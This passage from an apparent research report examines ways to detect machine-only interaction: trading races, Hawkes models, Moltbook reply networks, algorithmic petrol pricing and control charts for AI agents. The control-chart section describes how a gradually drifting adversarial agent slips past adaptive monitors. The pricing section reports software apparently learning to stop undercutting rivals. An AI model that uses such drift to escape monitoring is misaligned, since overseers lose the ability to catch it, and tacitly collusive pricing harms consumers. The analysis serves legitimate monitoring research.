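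Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found a way to rule out a direct response in some cases. They studied races to trade at an outdated price. For example, a share may become more expensive on one exchange while an old offer remains on another. Several programs then try to buy at the old price, and the owner's program may try to cancel the offer. Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had used an earlier model to explain why tiny differences in speed matter here. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so even if everyone sees the signal at the same moment, only the first to arrive gets the profit.

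Ordinary market records omit the losers of these races because their orders never trade. Aquilina and his co-authors obtained every message to and from the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts. A share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races on an average day. Together they lasted 0.043 seconds but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), the median was 46 and the mean was 79.

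A second trader could have been responding to the first only if its message arrived after the "information horizon". The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process the first message and report the result, and the fastest trader then needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond. A second message that arrived 46 microseconds after the first therefore cannot have been a response to it, although such a short delay does prove that machines were acting.

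The short margins partly reflect the method, which counted a race only if the second message arrived within the horizon, capped at 500 microseconds. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, the share of trading in races rose to 44%. The additional cases could include traders who responded to a rival as well as slower traders who responded to the original signal, and the two cannot be distinguished by delay alone.

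A race can still be part of a longer chain between machines. If a program moved the price on the first exchange, its trade directly triggered the race on the second. To establish this, an analyst would need synchronised records from both exchanges and a label showing whether the first trader was a program.

### Reply delays on Moltbook

Social platforms record which comment each reply answers, so an analyst doesn't have to guess which events are linked. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) used these links to study Moltbook's first week. Of about 223,000 comments, 9.6% received a direct reply. The median first reply came after 4.55 seconds, and 88% of first replies came within 30 seconds. In a smaller sample from Reddit, 36% of comments received a reply, but the replies took much longer.

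These replies came so fast that software almost certainly submitted most of them. But about 97% of the fast replies were in forums for social and casual talk. In technical and philosophical forums, the median delay was over 100 seconds, which is long enough for a person to reply.

Agents that follow a heartbeat can produce delays this short because the first reply can come from any agent. A single agent that wakes every four hours would take two hours on average to see a new comment, but if 25,000 such agents wake at different times, almost two wake every second. If they start with the newest comments, a comment gets an answer within seconds or not at all. Eziz mentions the platform's ranking of comments and scheduled activity as possible explanations for the pattern.

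Staggered heartbeats would not explain why the delays were so similar. For comments from accounts that owners had claimed, half of the first replies came within 4.42 seconds and 90% within 6.29. If replies arrived at random with a constant probability per second, the 90% mark would be more than three times the median. A few programs with a nearly fixed delay may have written most of these replies. They may even have been replying to themselves, since Eziz's definition of a reply doesn't exclude that. He also could not distinguish autonomous accounts from those that people were guiding.

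### The Hawkes process

Most records, including market prices, have no reply links. The Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, estimates the amount of triggering from the times alone. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It assumes that some events come from outside the system and that every event temporarily raises the chance of more. The expected number of events per unit of time, called the intensity, is

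λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the rate of outside events and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The function φ, called the kernel, gives the extra intensity that an event still contributes after a given delay. Adding up this extra intensity over all future time gives the branching ratio

n = ∫₀^∞ φ(s) ds

which is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

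A common choice of kernel is φ(s) = nβe^(−βs), where the influence of an event fades exponentially at rate β. Suppose outside events arrive at 0.1 per second, n is 0.7 and β is 0.5 per second. Each event then immediately raises the intensity by 0.35 events per second, and this extra intensity halves every 1.4 seconds. An analyst estimates μ, n and β by finding the values that make the recorded event times most probable.

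One outside event directly triggers n events on average. Each of those triggers another n, which makes n² in the next generation, and so on. If n is below 1, the expected total, including the outside event, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

The total is therefore about 1.4 events at n = 0.3, 3.3 at n = 0.7 and 20 at n = 0.95. All but one of these are triggered, so triggered events make up a fraction n of the total. At the critical value, n = 1, the expected total is infinite, and above it a single event may set off a chain that never ends.

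### A rise in S&P 500 futures

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to E-mini S&P 500 futures from 1998 to 2010. Each of their 24 million events was a change in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. They assumed an exponential kernel and a constant rate of outside events, and fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes.

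The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by autumn 2002 and 0.7 by the end of 2006, then mostly stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. If the model is right, each outside event led to about 1.4 price changes at the start of the period and between 3.3 and 5 at the end. To check whether busier trading caused the rise, Filimonov and Sornette kept the number of price changes per day but randomized their timing. This gave estimates well below those from the real data.

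They also compared two sharp falls in 2010. On April 27, after a credit rating agency downgraded Greece and Portugal, n stayed within its normal range. During the Flash Crash of May 6, it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95, and it was already unusually high before the sharpest part of the fall. Price drops and trading volumes were similar on both days, so the branching ratio seems to provide information that volume does not. But two days chosen afterwards cannot show how often an alarm based on n would go off without a crash.

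Filimonov and Sornette attribute the long-term rise in the branching ratio to algorithmic and high-frequency trading, mainly because these grew over the same years. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. The ratio doubled between 2000 and 2002, when high-frequency trading accounted for less than 10% of US share orders. It rose by only about 0.1 after 2005, although high-frequency trading grew by 164% between 2005 and 2009. Other kinds of algorithm may have spread earlier, and futures may have differed from shares, but the timing is still weak evidence that machines caused the increase.

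### The effect of memory

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed the same futures and found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They fitted two months of data at a time and used a power-law kernel, in which an event's influence fades quickly at first but never quite disappears. The fitted kernel fell roughly as s^(−1.15). The main change over the years was that the shortest reaction time, τ₀, became much shorter.

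Faster reactions alone can make n appear to rise, as a rough calculation shows. With such a kernel, the share of directly triggered events that arrive more than a time T later is about (τ₀/T)^0.15. If τ₀ is one second, 32% arrive after 30 minutes. If τ₀ is a hundredth of a second, 16% do. Even a perfect fit to 30-minute windows would therefore give a branching ratio of 0.68 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, although the true value is 1 in both.

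Hardiman and colleagues tested this by generating artificial data with n fixed at 1 and the reaction times they had estimated for each period. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to these data, the estimates of n were below 1 and rose over the years, much as in the 2012 paper. They agree that triggering within half an hour had increased and link this to faster trading. The two papers disagree about whether total triggering increased as well.

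Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* with their own artificial data, on which the long-memory method gave a value near 1 when the true value was much lower. The table includes tests from both sides.

| Artificial data | True n | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| Long memory, fitted with short memory in 30-minute windows | 1 | Below 1 and rising |
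| Independent events, with each day's rate copied from the real market | 0 | About 1 |
| Independent events grouped into one-second bundles, then spread over a millisecond | 0 | 0.86 |
| Long memory, with 1% of the gaps made twice as long as the longest | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Two periods joined together | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1 |

The test with daily rates has the simplest explanation. If Tuesday is three times as busy as Monday, Tuesday's events are closer together than a constant μ would predict, and the model can fit this only by treating some events as triggered by others. The standard check on the fit did not reveal the mistake. News causes a similar error when a model assumes that outside events follow the same pattern every day. On September 18, 2007, the US central bank cut interest rates more than investors expected, and trading surged. Such a model would count much of that surge as self-triggered.

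The kernel used by Hardiman and colleagues also allows several competing fits to the same data. For March and April 2001, Filimonov and Sornette found one fit with n = 1.11 and a better one with n = 0.08. When they searched for the best fit in every period, n was low until 2002, rose until 2006 and then varied between about 0.8 and 1.1. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about the early years, when the data were also worst because recorded times could be wrong by a second or more.

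Short windows reduce these problems but do not remove them. Filimonov and Sornette found that a change in the rate of events biases n upwards with any kernel. Trading accelerated sharply during the Flash Crash, so some of the rise to 0.95 could be an artefact. However, trading also surged on April 27 and the estimate stayed steady, which counts against this.

Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the rate of outside events, μ, vary and used a statistical criterion to choose how flexible it should be. They strongly reject the claim that the markets they studied are critical. Their approach addresses the most obvious weakness of the long-memory estimates, but it cannot completely settle whether the markets are critical. A slow rise in activity can come from more outside events or from events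 that trigger others hours later, and a sufficiently flexible μ can absorb both. As the 2013 reply notes, setting μ close to the total rate of events pushes n towards zero.

### Self-triggered and machine-triggered events

Even a reliable estimate of n would not show that machines were responsible. The model uses the times of events, not information about who caused them. People who sell because others are selling also produce a high branching ratio. Filimonov and Sornette mention earlier studies that found near-critical behaviour in book sales and YouTube views, although those studies had selected the most successful books and videos.

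Triggering doesn't have to involve two parties either. When an algorithm splits one investor's large order into hundreds of small ones, the model may treat each price change as a result of earlier ones, although they all stem from a single decision.

Combining the Hawkes process with response times would measure machine-only interaction more directly. An analyst could add up the kernel over only the first second after an event, rather than all future time, to count only triggering that is too fast for a person. In the long-memory example with n = 1 and a shortest reaction time of 0.01 seconds, about half of the directly triggered events arrive within a second. The restricted branching ratio is then 0.5, and a chain in which every link takes less than a second contains two events on average, including the first. A market can therefore be critical overall while its machine-speed chains remain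 short. This measure would also avoid some of the dispute about long memory, though bundled timestamps and sudden news could still inflate it.

If the record identifies which participants are machines, the model can use a separate kernel for each direction of influence: machine to machine, machine to human, human to machine and human to human. The machine-to-machine branching ratio is then the quantity of interest. With exponential kernels, this model has ten parameters, compared with three for the basic version. Modeling each participant separately soon becomes impractical, since ten participants require 210 parameters and a thousand would require about two million. An analyst would have to group agents, for example by owner or base model, and separate an agent's effect on others from its effect on itself.

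### Hawkes models and AI agents

Several recent projects use Hawkes processes to set when simulated AI agents act. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) found that language-model agents in a simulated email network responded too readily. To address this, it uses a Hawkes process to control when each agent may act, with daily and weekly rhythms and bursts that depend on the agent's own recent activity. The language model still determines how the agent responds to others. In *HawkesLLM* (2026), the process selects the next agent and when it acts, and the language model writes the text. *POSIM* (2026) uses a Hawkes process to select which simulated social media users act at each step.

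The branching ratio in such simulations is largely an input, so they provide little evidence about how strongly deployed agents trigger one another. The email study suggests that agents without such a control might have a higher ratio than people, and that a simulation tuned to human timing could hide this difference.

On Moltbook, Eziz fitted an exponential curve to the reply delays but did not estimate a full Hawkes model. The curve fitted badly, so he gave it little weight. It implied a median delay of 40 seconds, while the observed median was 4.55 seconds. Counting the reply links directly gives a branching ratio of 0.134 for chains of comments, which is the average number of direct replies per comment. At that ratio, each comment made directly on a post would lead to about 1.15 comments in total, including itself. Few threads went deep. On average, a post with any comments received 5.57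 direct comments, each direct comment received 0.153 replies, and each of those replies received 0.008 replies.

The branching ratio is much higher if posts count as events too. The platform had about 120,000 posts and 223,000 comments in that week, so 65% of all events were responses. The comment record has a gap of almost 42 hours, and leaving out posts from that period raises the figure to 73%. An analyst could therefore report a branching ratio of 0.13 or about 0.7 for the same platform, depending on whether a comment on a post counts as a triggered event.

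A reply link also shows only what an agent answered. If the agent follows a heartbeat, something else may have made it act. To identify the cause, the platform would have to record whether a notification, a scheduled check or a person's instruction triggered the agent.

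## Finding the date of a switch from behaviour alone

Records of what triggered each action are rare. But when a business moves a task from a person to a program, its behaviour may change abruptly, and ordinary records can then show roughly when it switched. Economists have used this method to work out which German petrol stations switched to pricing software, and what happened to prices where two competing stations both switched.

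### Trying every week

German petrol stations must report each price change to a federal agency within a minute, so that drivers can compare prices. They don't have to report whether a person or a program chose the price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) analysed data on 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. According to trade publications, pricing software that learns from data became widely available in Germany in 2017.

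To date the switch at each station, they used the Quandt likelihood-ratio test, which tries every week in turn as the possible break. Let yₜ be the station's average number of price changes per day in week t. For a candidate week τ, the analyst fits

yₜ = α + βDₜ + γXₜ + εₜ

where Dₜ is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on, Xₜ is the price of crude oil, and εₜ is the error. The coefficient β is the size of the jump. An F-statistic then measures how much the jump improves the fit:

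F(τ) = (S₀ − S₁) / [S₁/(n − k)]

Here S₀ is the sum of squared errors without the jump, S₁ is the sum with it, n is the number of weeks and k is the number of fitted coefficients. The week with the largest F is the best candidate for the break.

Suppose a station averages 6, 5, 7, 6, 9, 10, 8 and 9 price changes a day in eight successive weeks. If we ignore the oil price, the squared errors add up to 22 without a jump and to 4 with a jump after week 4, when the average rises from 6 to 9. This gives F = (22 − 4)/(4/6) = 27. A jump after week 3 or week 5 gives an F of only 5.8.

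Picking the largest of many values makes a high F more likely by chance, so the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 8.68, compared with about 3.9 for a date chosen in advance. Assad and colleagues also excluded the first and last 15% of weeks as possible breaks, because an average over a few weeks is unreliable. In a three-year record, the test therefore can't date a switch until more than five months afterwards.

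### Almost every station has a break

The draft applied the test to three measures: the number of price changes, their average size, and the response time to the nearest rival. Nearly every station had a significant break in at least one measure, and 12,919 of 13,022 had one in the number of price changes. A significant break in one measure therefore does little to distinguish stations with software from those without it.

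Assad and colleagues counted a station as an adopter if its best candidate dates for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. They found 3,323 adopters, about a quarter of the 13,022 stations, although the draft says approximately 30%. More than half of the adopters' dates were in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software was supposedly spreading.

The breaks were changes of degree. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from 6.2 a day to 9.1, and those with a break in response time went from 63 minutes to 54. A response time of 54 minutes is still far too slow to identify a machine. Response time is measured as the minutes until a station's next price change, whatever prompted it, so more frequent changes shorten it automatically. The test for a break in response time controls for this.

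Some of the matching dates are probably coincidences. If the two measures broke independently, with each of the roughly 109 eligible weeks equally likely, their dates would fall within four weeks of each other about 8% of the time. That would give around 940 matches among the 11,603 stations with a significant break in the size of price changes. Matching breaks in size and number appeared at 2,465 stations, which is more than chance would produce, but chance could account for over a third of them.

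The concentration in mid-2017 is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a measure rises steadily over the whole record, the single jump that fits it best is exactly in the middle. The middle of this record is the start of July 2017, so two measures with slow trends would both appear to break around then. Assad and colleagues found that F usually had one peak, with its second-highest value typically in a neighbouring week, but a slow trend would produce the same result. Adoption rates differed between brands, which a trend across the whole market would not explain. Repeating the test on a period with a different midpoint would be a better check.

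It is also uncertain which software arrived in 2017. A trade magazine advertised a product from the Danish company a2i Systems as available in Germany since that summer, and Harrington (2024) describes it as widely adopted there. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market. Other suppliers may have been active there. A station that adopted software before 2016 would have no break to find.

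Human decisions can also cause breaks that coincide. In 2015, Shell began matching the lowest price among nearby stations for its loyalty-card holders, and Shell and its rival Aral later introduced a price jump around midday. The two brands made up about 67% of the stations with breaks in both price-change size and response time in mid-2016. The draft's main results held after the researchers removed markets with a Shell station.

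The version that Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published in the *Journal of Political Economy* no longer measures the size of price changes. Instead, it measures how strongly a station responds to shocks in the price of crude oil and in the local weather, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. A station needs matching breaks in two of the four measures to qualify, and about 20% do. The new measures seem better, since the software might make price changes either larger or smaller, while suppliers advertise that it takes costs and weather into account.

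### Two switches in one market

Dating each station's switch separately lets researchers compare local markets where people set both prices, where a person competes with a program, and where two programs compete. The draft treats a postcode area with two stations as a market. Of nearly 1,300 such markets, neither station switched in 780 and only one did in 390. Both switched in roughly a hundred, so the main result depends on a small part of the data.

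Stations that adopt software may differ from the others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental-variable estimate, which relies only on the part of a station's adoption that can be predicted from the share of other stations of the same brand that had adopted. A brand's head office can encourage all its stations to use the software, but conditions at one station are unlikely to prompt it to do so.

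The margin is the price minus tax and the wholesale cost. When both stations adopted, it rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%. When only one did, it did not change significantly. The estimated increase is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. It has also varied between versions, from 28% in the September 2020 draft to almost 40% in the final analysis. In that analysis, which covers markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all the stations adopted.

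The next table shows the draft's estimates by time since both stations adopted. Each estimate is relative to markets without adopters, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Time since both adopted | Margin (cents per litre) | Chance of matching a rival's price cut within 5 minutes (percentage points) | Chance that the usually dearer station undercuts the other (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
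| Up to 6 months | +0.6 (0.4) | +6.2 (2.3) | −3.1 (2.4) |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 (0.6) | +7.9 (2.9) | −6.3 (2.8) |
| Over 12 months | +3.9 (1.8) | +22.7 (10.3) | −21.3 (10.2) |

Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs gradually learned not to compete. If a rival matches every price cut within minutes, cutting the price wins few customers, so a program that learns from experience should eventually stop doing it. The researchers found no similar increase in the matching of price rises.

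The one-year delay is less clear than this account suggests. The margin estimates rise from the start, and the last two differ by much less than the margin of error. Undercutting happened on only about 10% of days in markets without adopters, so it cannot have fallen by 21 percentage points. Two programs could also cut their prices within five minutes of each other because both were responding to a fall in wholesale prices. Common signals cause the same problem in fast trading.

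Even if the programs did raise margins, they may not have learned to do so independently. In *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, Harrington proposes a test for whether firms have an illegal agreement to adopt the same supplier's algorithm. If they do, adopters charge more as more firms adopt. Otherwise, their prices don't depend on how many others have adopted. He says the German study found the pattern that fits an agreement. Nobody outside the companies knows which stations shared a supplier, so Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to carry out a census of pricing software.

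A station can also be mislabelled as an adopter if a person there responds to a rival's new software by changing prices more often. Many markets have only one adopter, which suggests that this is not usual. Leaving out about 30 markets where both stations switched in the same month did not change the results.

The test probably missed some adopters, which can make an instrumental-variable estimate too high, so the draft's estimates may not be the lower bounds it claims. They would be if the draft had simply compared adopters with other stations. Suppose adoption is 50 percentage points higher at one brand than at another, and the first brand's average margin has risen by 0.4 cents more. The effect per adopter is then 0.4/0.5, or 0.8 cents. If the test detects only half of the adopters, the measured gap in adoption is 25 points and the estimate doubles to 1.6 cents.

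The study's comparison of markets where one station adopted software with markets where both did is its most useful part for detecting machine-only interaction. A market can become machine-only when the second station adopts the software, provided the owners leave it alone. One supplier reports that 80–90% of owners do not customise or interfere with its software's default operation. An analyst who dated only one station's switch, or who looked for very fast reactions, would miss the change in the market.

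### Baselines that follow the system

The Quandt test needs a finished record, but a monitor has to check each observation as it arrives. Factories do this with control charts, which the engineer Walter Shewhart described in a 1931 book. A control chart tracks a measurement, such as the width of a bolt, and raises an alarm when the measurement is too far from its usual value.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted the method to groups of AI agents. The measurement comes from the agents' answers to a fixed set of questions:

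1. At each time step, the monitor asks every agent the same questions, and a language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
2. The distance between two agents is the overall difference between their lists, and the monitor can compare an agent with its earlier self in the same way.
3. A standard scaling method places every agent at every time step on a map that preserves these distances as well as possible.
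4. The monitor compares the whole group's positions at different times, and a second round of scaling reduces the group's state at time t to a single number, φ(t).

The alarm goes off when φ(t) is more than k standard deviations from its mean over a reference period. This period is an early stretch of the record for a fixed baseline and the most recent w steps for an adaptive one.

To compare fixed and adaptive baselines, Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that learned by asking one another questions. Forty questions had permanent answers, and ten had answers that changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep updating their memories. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. Ordinary learning repeatedly set off false alarms when the baseline was fixed on steps 100 to 300, but an adaptive baseline of 200 steps avoided most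 of them.

Starting at step 400, one agent gave other agents a meaningless stock phrase instead of an answer, eventually 75% of the time. When it made the change over 10 steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved along with the group's behaviour and it raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden change but stayed low after the gradual one.

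For example, suppose φ normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, then starts drifting up by 0.01 per step. After 800 steps it has moved by 8, which is easy to detect against a fixed baseline. But the average of the last 200 steps is only about 1 below the current value. The drift also raises the standard deviation within that window to about 1.15, so a limit of three standard deviations is almost 3.5 above the average.

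Faster drift is not necessarily easier to detect. Once a steady drift fills the window, the gap and the limits grow together, and the average gap never exceeds about 1.7 standard deviations, however fast the drift is. The chart can detect such a drift only near its start, while the window still contains enough of the old behaviour. Helm and colleagues similarly prove that an adaptive chart can detect a sudden, permanent shift only during the first w steps.

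They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every adversary. Their proof covers adaptive charts and relies on assumptions that the simulation doesn't meet, including that normal readings are independent. Adding up small deviations over time doesn't solve the problem if the baseline still moves, though an adversary would find it harder to evade two kinds of chart at once. A practical compromise might be to also keep a fixed baseline and have a person decide when to reset it.

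This matters for machine-only activity because people often withdraw gradually. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approved fewer individual actions than newcomers, and German petrol brands adopted software station by station over several years. An adaptive chart of a whole platform or market could adjust to either change without flagging it, even if each participant switched abruptly. A separate chart for each participant would help in that case, but Helm and colleagues warn that this would produce more false alarms.

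The simulated system was machine-only from the beginning, so the experiment tested whether a chart could detect a change in what agents say, not whether it could detect people leaving. The method requires permission to question every agent. On Moltbook, outsiders can only read what agents post, so a monitor would have to rely on public activity. The researchers built the map from the complete record of the simulation, and live use would require a map fixed in advance.

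### Edited instructions on Moltbook

Public activity on Moltbook has several abrupt breaks, many of which coincide with edits to the instruction files that agents download from the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of these files and found six edits during their study. They then compared activity in the week before each edit with activity in the week after it, or in the four days after it for the last edit.

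| Date (2026) | Edit | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| February 5 | Check the platform every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts that received a comment: 90.1% → 32.0% |
| February 8 | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | Actions on an agent's first day: 32.9 → 4.0 |
| February 14 | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main forum | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 → 4,167 |
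| February 25 | Puzzles to verify new posts, and looser rules on following others | Posts per day: 12,176 → 31,629 |
| Around March 1 | Complete redesign of the heartbeat checklist | Posts per day: down 48% |

An analyst using a structural-break test could mistake several of these changes for agents taking over from people, or the reverse. The edits changed the agents' instructions, but they did not replace human operators with agents or remove agents from their owners' control. Requiring breaks in two measures would not prevent the mistake, because one edit can affect several measures. After the edit of February 5, for example, the median wait for a first comment also rose, from 36 to 51 seconds.

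That edit did let agents run eight times as many cycles between their owners' checks. A monitor should record this kind of change separately from a change in who starts or approves the activity.

Even when the date of an edit is known, its effect can remain unclear. Cryptocurrency posts in the main forum fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Total posting in the forum therefore dropped by about 80%, so most of the decline would probably have happened without the ban. The week before the ban included a burst of mass posting on February 11 and 12, which Zerhoudi and colleagues also attribute to an instruction change, although none of the six edits falls on those days. The periods around the last two edits also overlap, so part of the 48% fall may be the end of the surge that followed February 25.

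A dated log of edits would at least let an analyst check whether a break has an obvious explanation. The platform could learn more by giving each new instruction to a random half of the agents first. A sudden change in both halves would suggest another cause, although agents with the new instruction could still influence the rest through their posts.

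## The shape of the interaction graph

An agent's posts can influence another agent only if that agent reads them, and public replies show some of the cases where it did. An analyst can build an interaction graph from these replies and compare its shape with those of human networks. Several studies of Moltbook found that agents seldom replied to accounts that had replied to them. Other machines seem to reciprocate. Trading programs have apparently passed the same contracts back and forth for seconds, and bots on Wikipedia undid one another's edits for years.

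### From logs to measures

An analyst building a graph has to decide what counts as a participant, what counts as a link and how long a period to cover. *Trading Networks*, by Adamic, Brunetti and colleagues, uses 7.2 million trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from August 2009. It makes a separate graph for every 600 consecutive trades, a period that averaged about 41 seconds. Each point is a trading account, and an arrow runs from seller to buyer. Repeated sales from one account to the same buyer count as one arrow.

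Four measures describe most of what researchers have looked for in such graphs:

- Reciprocity is the share of arrows that are returned. If m pairs of accounts have arrows in both directions and there are L arrows in total, reciprocity is 2m/L.
- Degree is the number of arrows an account sends or receives. Degree concentration is the extent to which a few accounts have most of them.
- Clustering is the tendency of an account's contacts to be in contact with each other. The usual formula is three times the number of triangles, divided by the number of chains in which one account links two others.
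- Thread depth is a comment's distance from the original post. A direct comment has depth 1, and a reply to it has depth 2.

### Three reciprocity figures for one platform

Li drew an arrow from one Moltbook account to another if the first had commented on the second's post. Among 68,207 arrows he found 371 mutual pairs, which gives a reciprocity of 742/68,207, or 1.09%. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% in a much larger crawl. Holtz (2026) found 19.7% in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, which covers only the platform's first three and a half days.

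| Study | Period | Arrows | Mutual pairs | Reciprocity | Human range used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | 70,145 | 6,899 | 19.7% | 30–70% |
| Li | 14 days | 68,207 | 371 | 1.09% | 20–30% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 1,151,825 | 18,855 | 3.3% | 22–60% |

Holtz's figure almost reaches the bottom of Li's human range, so Moltbook can look nearly as reciprocal as human networks or less than one-twentieth as reciprocal, depending on the study and the baseline. The baselines also mix different kinds of link. Zerhoudi and colleagues use 22%, the share of mutual follows on Twitter. A follow takes one click and lasts until someone cancels it, whereas someone has to write each reply.

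Part of the gap between Holtz's and Li's results probably comes from how they drew the arrows between agents. Holtz links each comment to the author of the post or comment it answers, while Li links it to the author of the post it appears under. If agent A writes a post, B comments on it, and A replies to B, Holtz records an arrow in each direction. Li records only the arrow from B to A, so the exchange counts as unreturned. Holtz's data contain roughly 8,000 replies to comments, enough to account for most of his mutual pairs.

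Li also had only 11.6% of the comments made during his study. A mutual pair appears mutual in a sample only if the sample includes comments in both directions. If the sample includes each comment with probability q, and each arrow depends on a single comment, the measured reciprocity is q times the true value, so a true reciprocity of 9.4% would be measured as 1.09%. This correction does not apply exactly, because Li collected all comments up to February 5 and favoured busy posts afterwards. He acknowledges that his sampling may bias the network results.

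A few very active accounts can also lower reciprocity. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all of them on one day. In a network with 1,000 arrows, of which 250 are returned, reciprocity is 25%. If a script then comments once on a post by each of 10,000 other accounts and nobody answers, reciprocity falls to 2.3%, even though no other account has changed its behaviour.

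Li's graph includes every account with a link, and by his timing test more than half of the accounts he could classify were human-influenced. He presents the 1.09% reciprocity as a property of autonomous agents, but to connect low reciprocity with autonomy, he would have to calculate it separately for autonomous and human-influenced accounts.

### What chance would produce

Some arrows are returned by accident. If n interactions fall at random on P possible directed pairs, the chance that any given direction has at least one is

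r = 1 − e^(−n/P)

which is also the expected reciprocity. Li's 22,620 accounts form about 512 million directed pairs, so 68,207 random interactions would give a reciprocity of 0.013%. The observed figure is low compared with human networks but about 80 times higher than this.

The formula assumes that all accounts are equally active, and unequal activity can change the result a great deal. If account i sends sᵢ arrows and receives tᵢ, chance reciprocity is approximately (Σ sᵢtᵢ)²/L³. With 1,000 accounts that each send and receive 10 arrows, this comes to 1%. If instead 100 accounts send and receive 55 each and the other 900 send and receive 5 each, the total is still 10,000 arrows, but chance reciprocity rises to about 10%, because the busy accounts often send arrows to each other by chance.

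Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, controlled for how many links each account sent and received. They compared the real graph with many copies in which they had swapped the ends of links at random while keeping those counts the same. Groups of three accounts that included a mutual link were rarer in the real graph than in the copies. This suggests that agents returned fewer links than their activity alone would predict.

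Account turnover might explain the shortfall. Rewiring can join two accounts that were never active at the same time, but an agent can't answer a comment after its owner has shut it down. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of accounts with at least five actions had gone silent more than two days before the crawl ended. Rewiring only among accounts active on the same day would make the comparison fairer.

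The agents' routine may explain the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook's agents keep no lasting memory between sessions, and nothing in the heartbeat routine they describe sends an agent back to an account that answered it earlier. Li similarly reports that 85.9% of first contacts between two accounts came through the feed. He inferred this from the post having fewer than ten upvotes at the time, which is weak evidence because most Moltbook posts have few upvotes however an agent finds them.

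A person hired to comment on the newest posts all day, without ever checking for replies, would produce the same one-way links. Low reciprocity is therefore better evidence that an account follows a routine than of whether a person or a machine is running it. Moltbook could test this by adding "answer replies to your own posts" to the checklist of a random half of its agents. If their reciprocity rose, the instruction would be the cause, since human involvement would not have increased.

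### Flat threads and absent authors

Threads on Moltbook are also shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that of 519,297 posts with at least one comment, 85.6% had only direct comments, with no replies to them. Only 0.5% reached a depth of three. In 91.4% of threads, the author never came back to comment. The researchers cite a figure of 30–40% for Reddit authors who take part in their own threads, so most are absent there too.

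Short threads are flat more often because they offer fewer chances for a reply, and the median thread had two commenters. In Eziz's Reddit sample, a comment had a 36% chance of receiving a reply. At that rate, a thread with two direct comments would be flat 41% of the time, compared with 87% at the 6.5% reply rate Holtz found on Moltbook. The crawl also exaggerates the flatness somewhat, because Moltbook's interface does not deliver deep threads in full and Zerhoudi and colleagues collected complete versions of only 7,243 busy threads.

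Even the direct comments may not really respond to the posts. A language model that classifies arguments labeled 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post, although a friendly greeting would also get that label. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. An advertisement pasted under a thousand posts adds a thousand arrows to the graph, even though its text doesn't depend on any of the posts.

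Li's half-lives describe how fast features of the text, such as its length, shrink from one level of a thread to the next, not how long conversations last. He fitted an exponential curve to 267 threads that reached a depth of at least two. The half-life was 0.58 levels for threads started by accounts he classed as human-influenced and 0.72 for those started by autonomous accounts.

The word counts Li reports do not follow either curve. In the human-seeded threads, posts averaged 119 words, direct comments 65 and replies 16, whereas a half-life of 0.58 predicts 36 for comments and 11 for replies. In the autonomous threads, the averages were 67, 68 and 38, whereas the curve predicts 26 for comments and 10 for replies. Li's conclusion that both kinds of thread converge within two turns does not match these lengths, which are closest at depth 1 and separate again at depth 2, where autonomous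 replies are more than twice as long. People also tend to write shorter replies than posts, so even a good fit would need human threads for comparison.

### Features shared with human networks

Moltbook looks ordinary on other measures. Holtz found that activity per account has a heavy tail, with a power-law exponent of 1.70, that accounts fall into 14 communities, and that the average distance between two accounts is 2.91 steps. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a similar average distance, 3.44 steps, and about the same degree of separation between communities. Hou and Ji found more distinct communities in Moltbook than in their rewired graphs.

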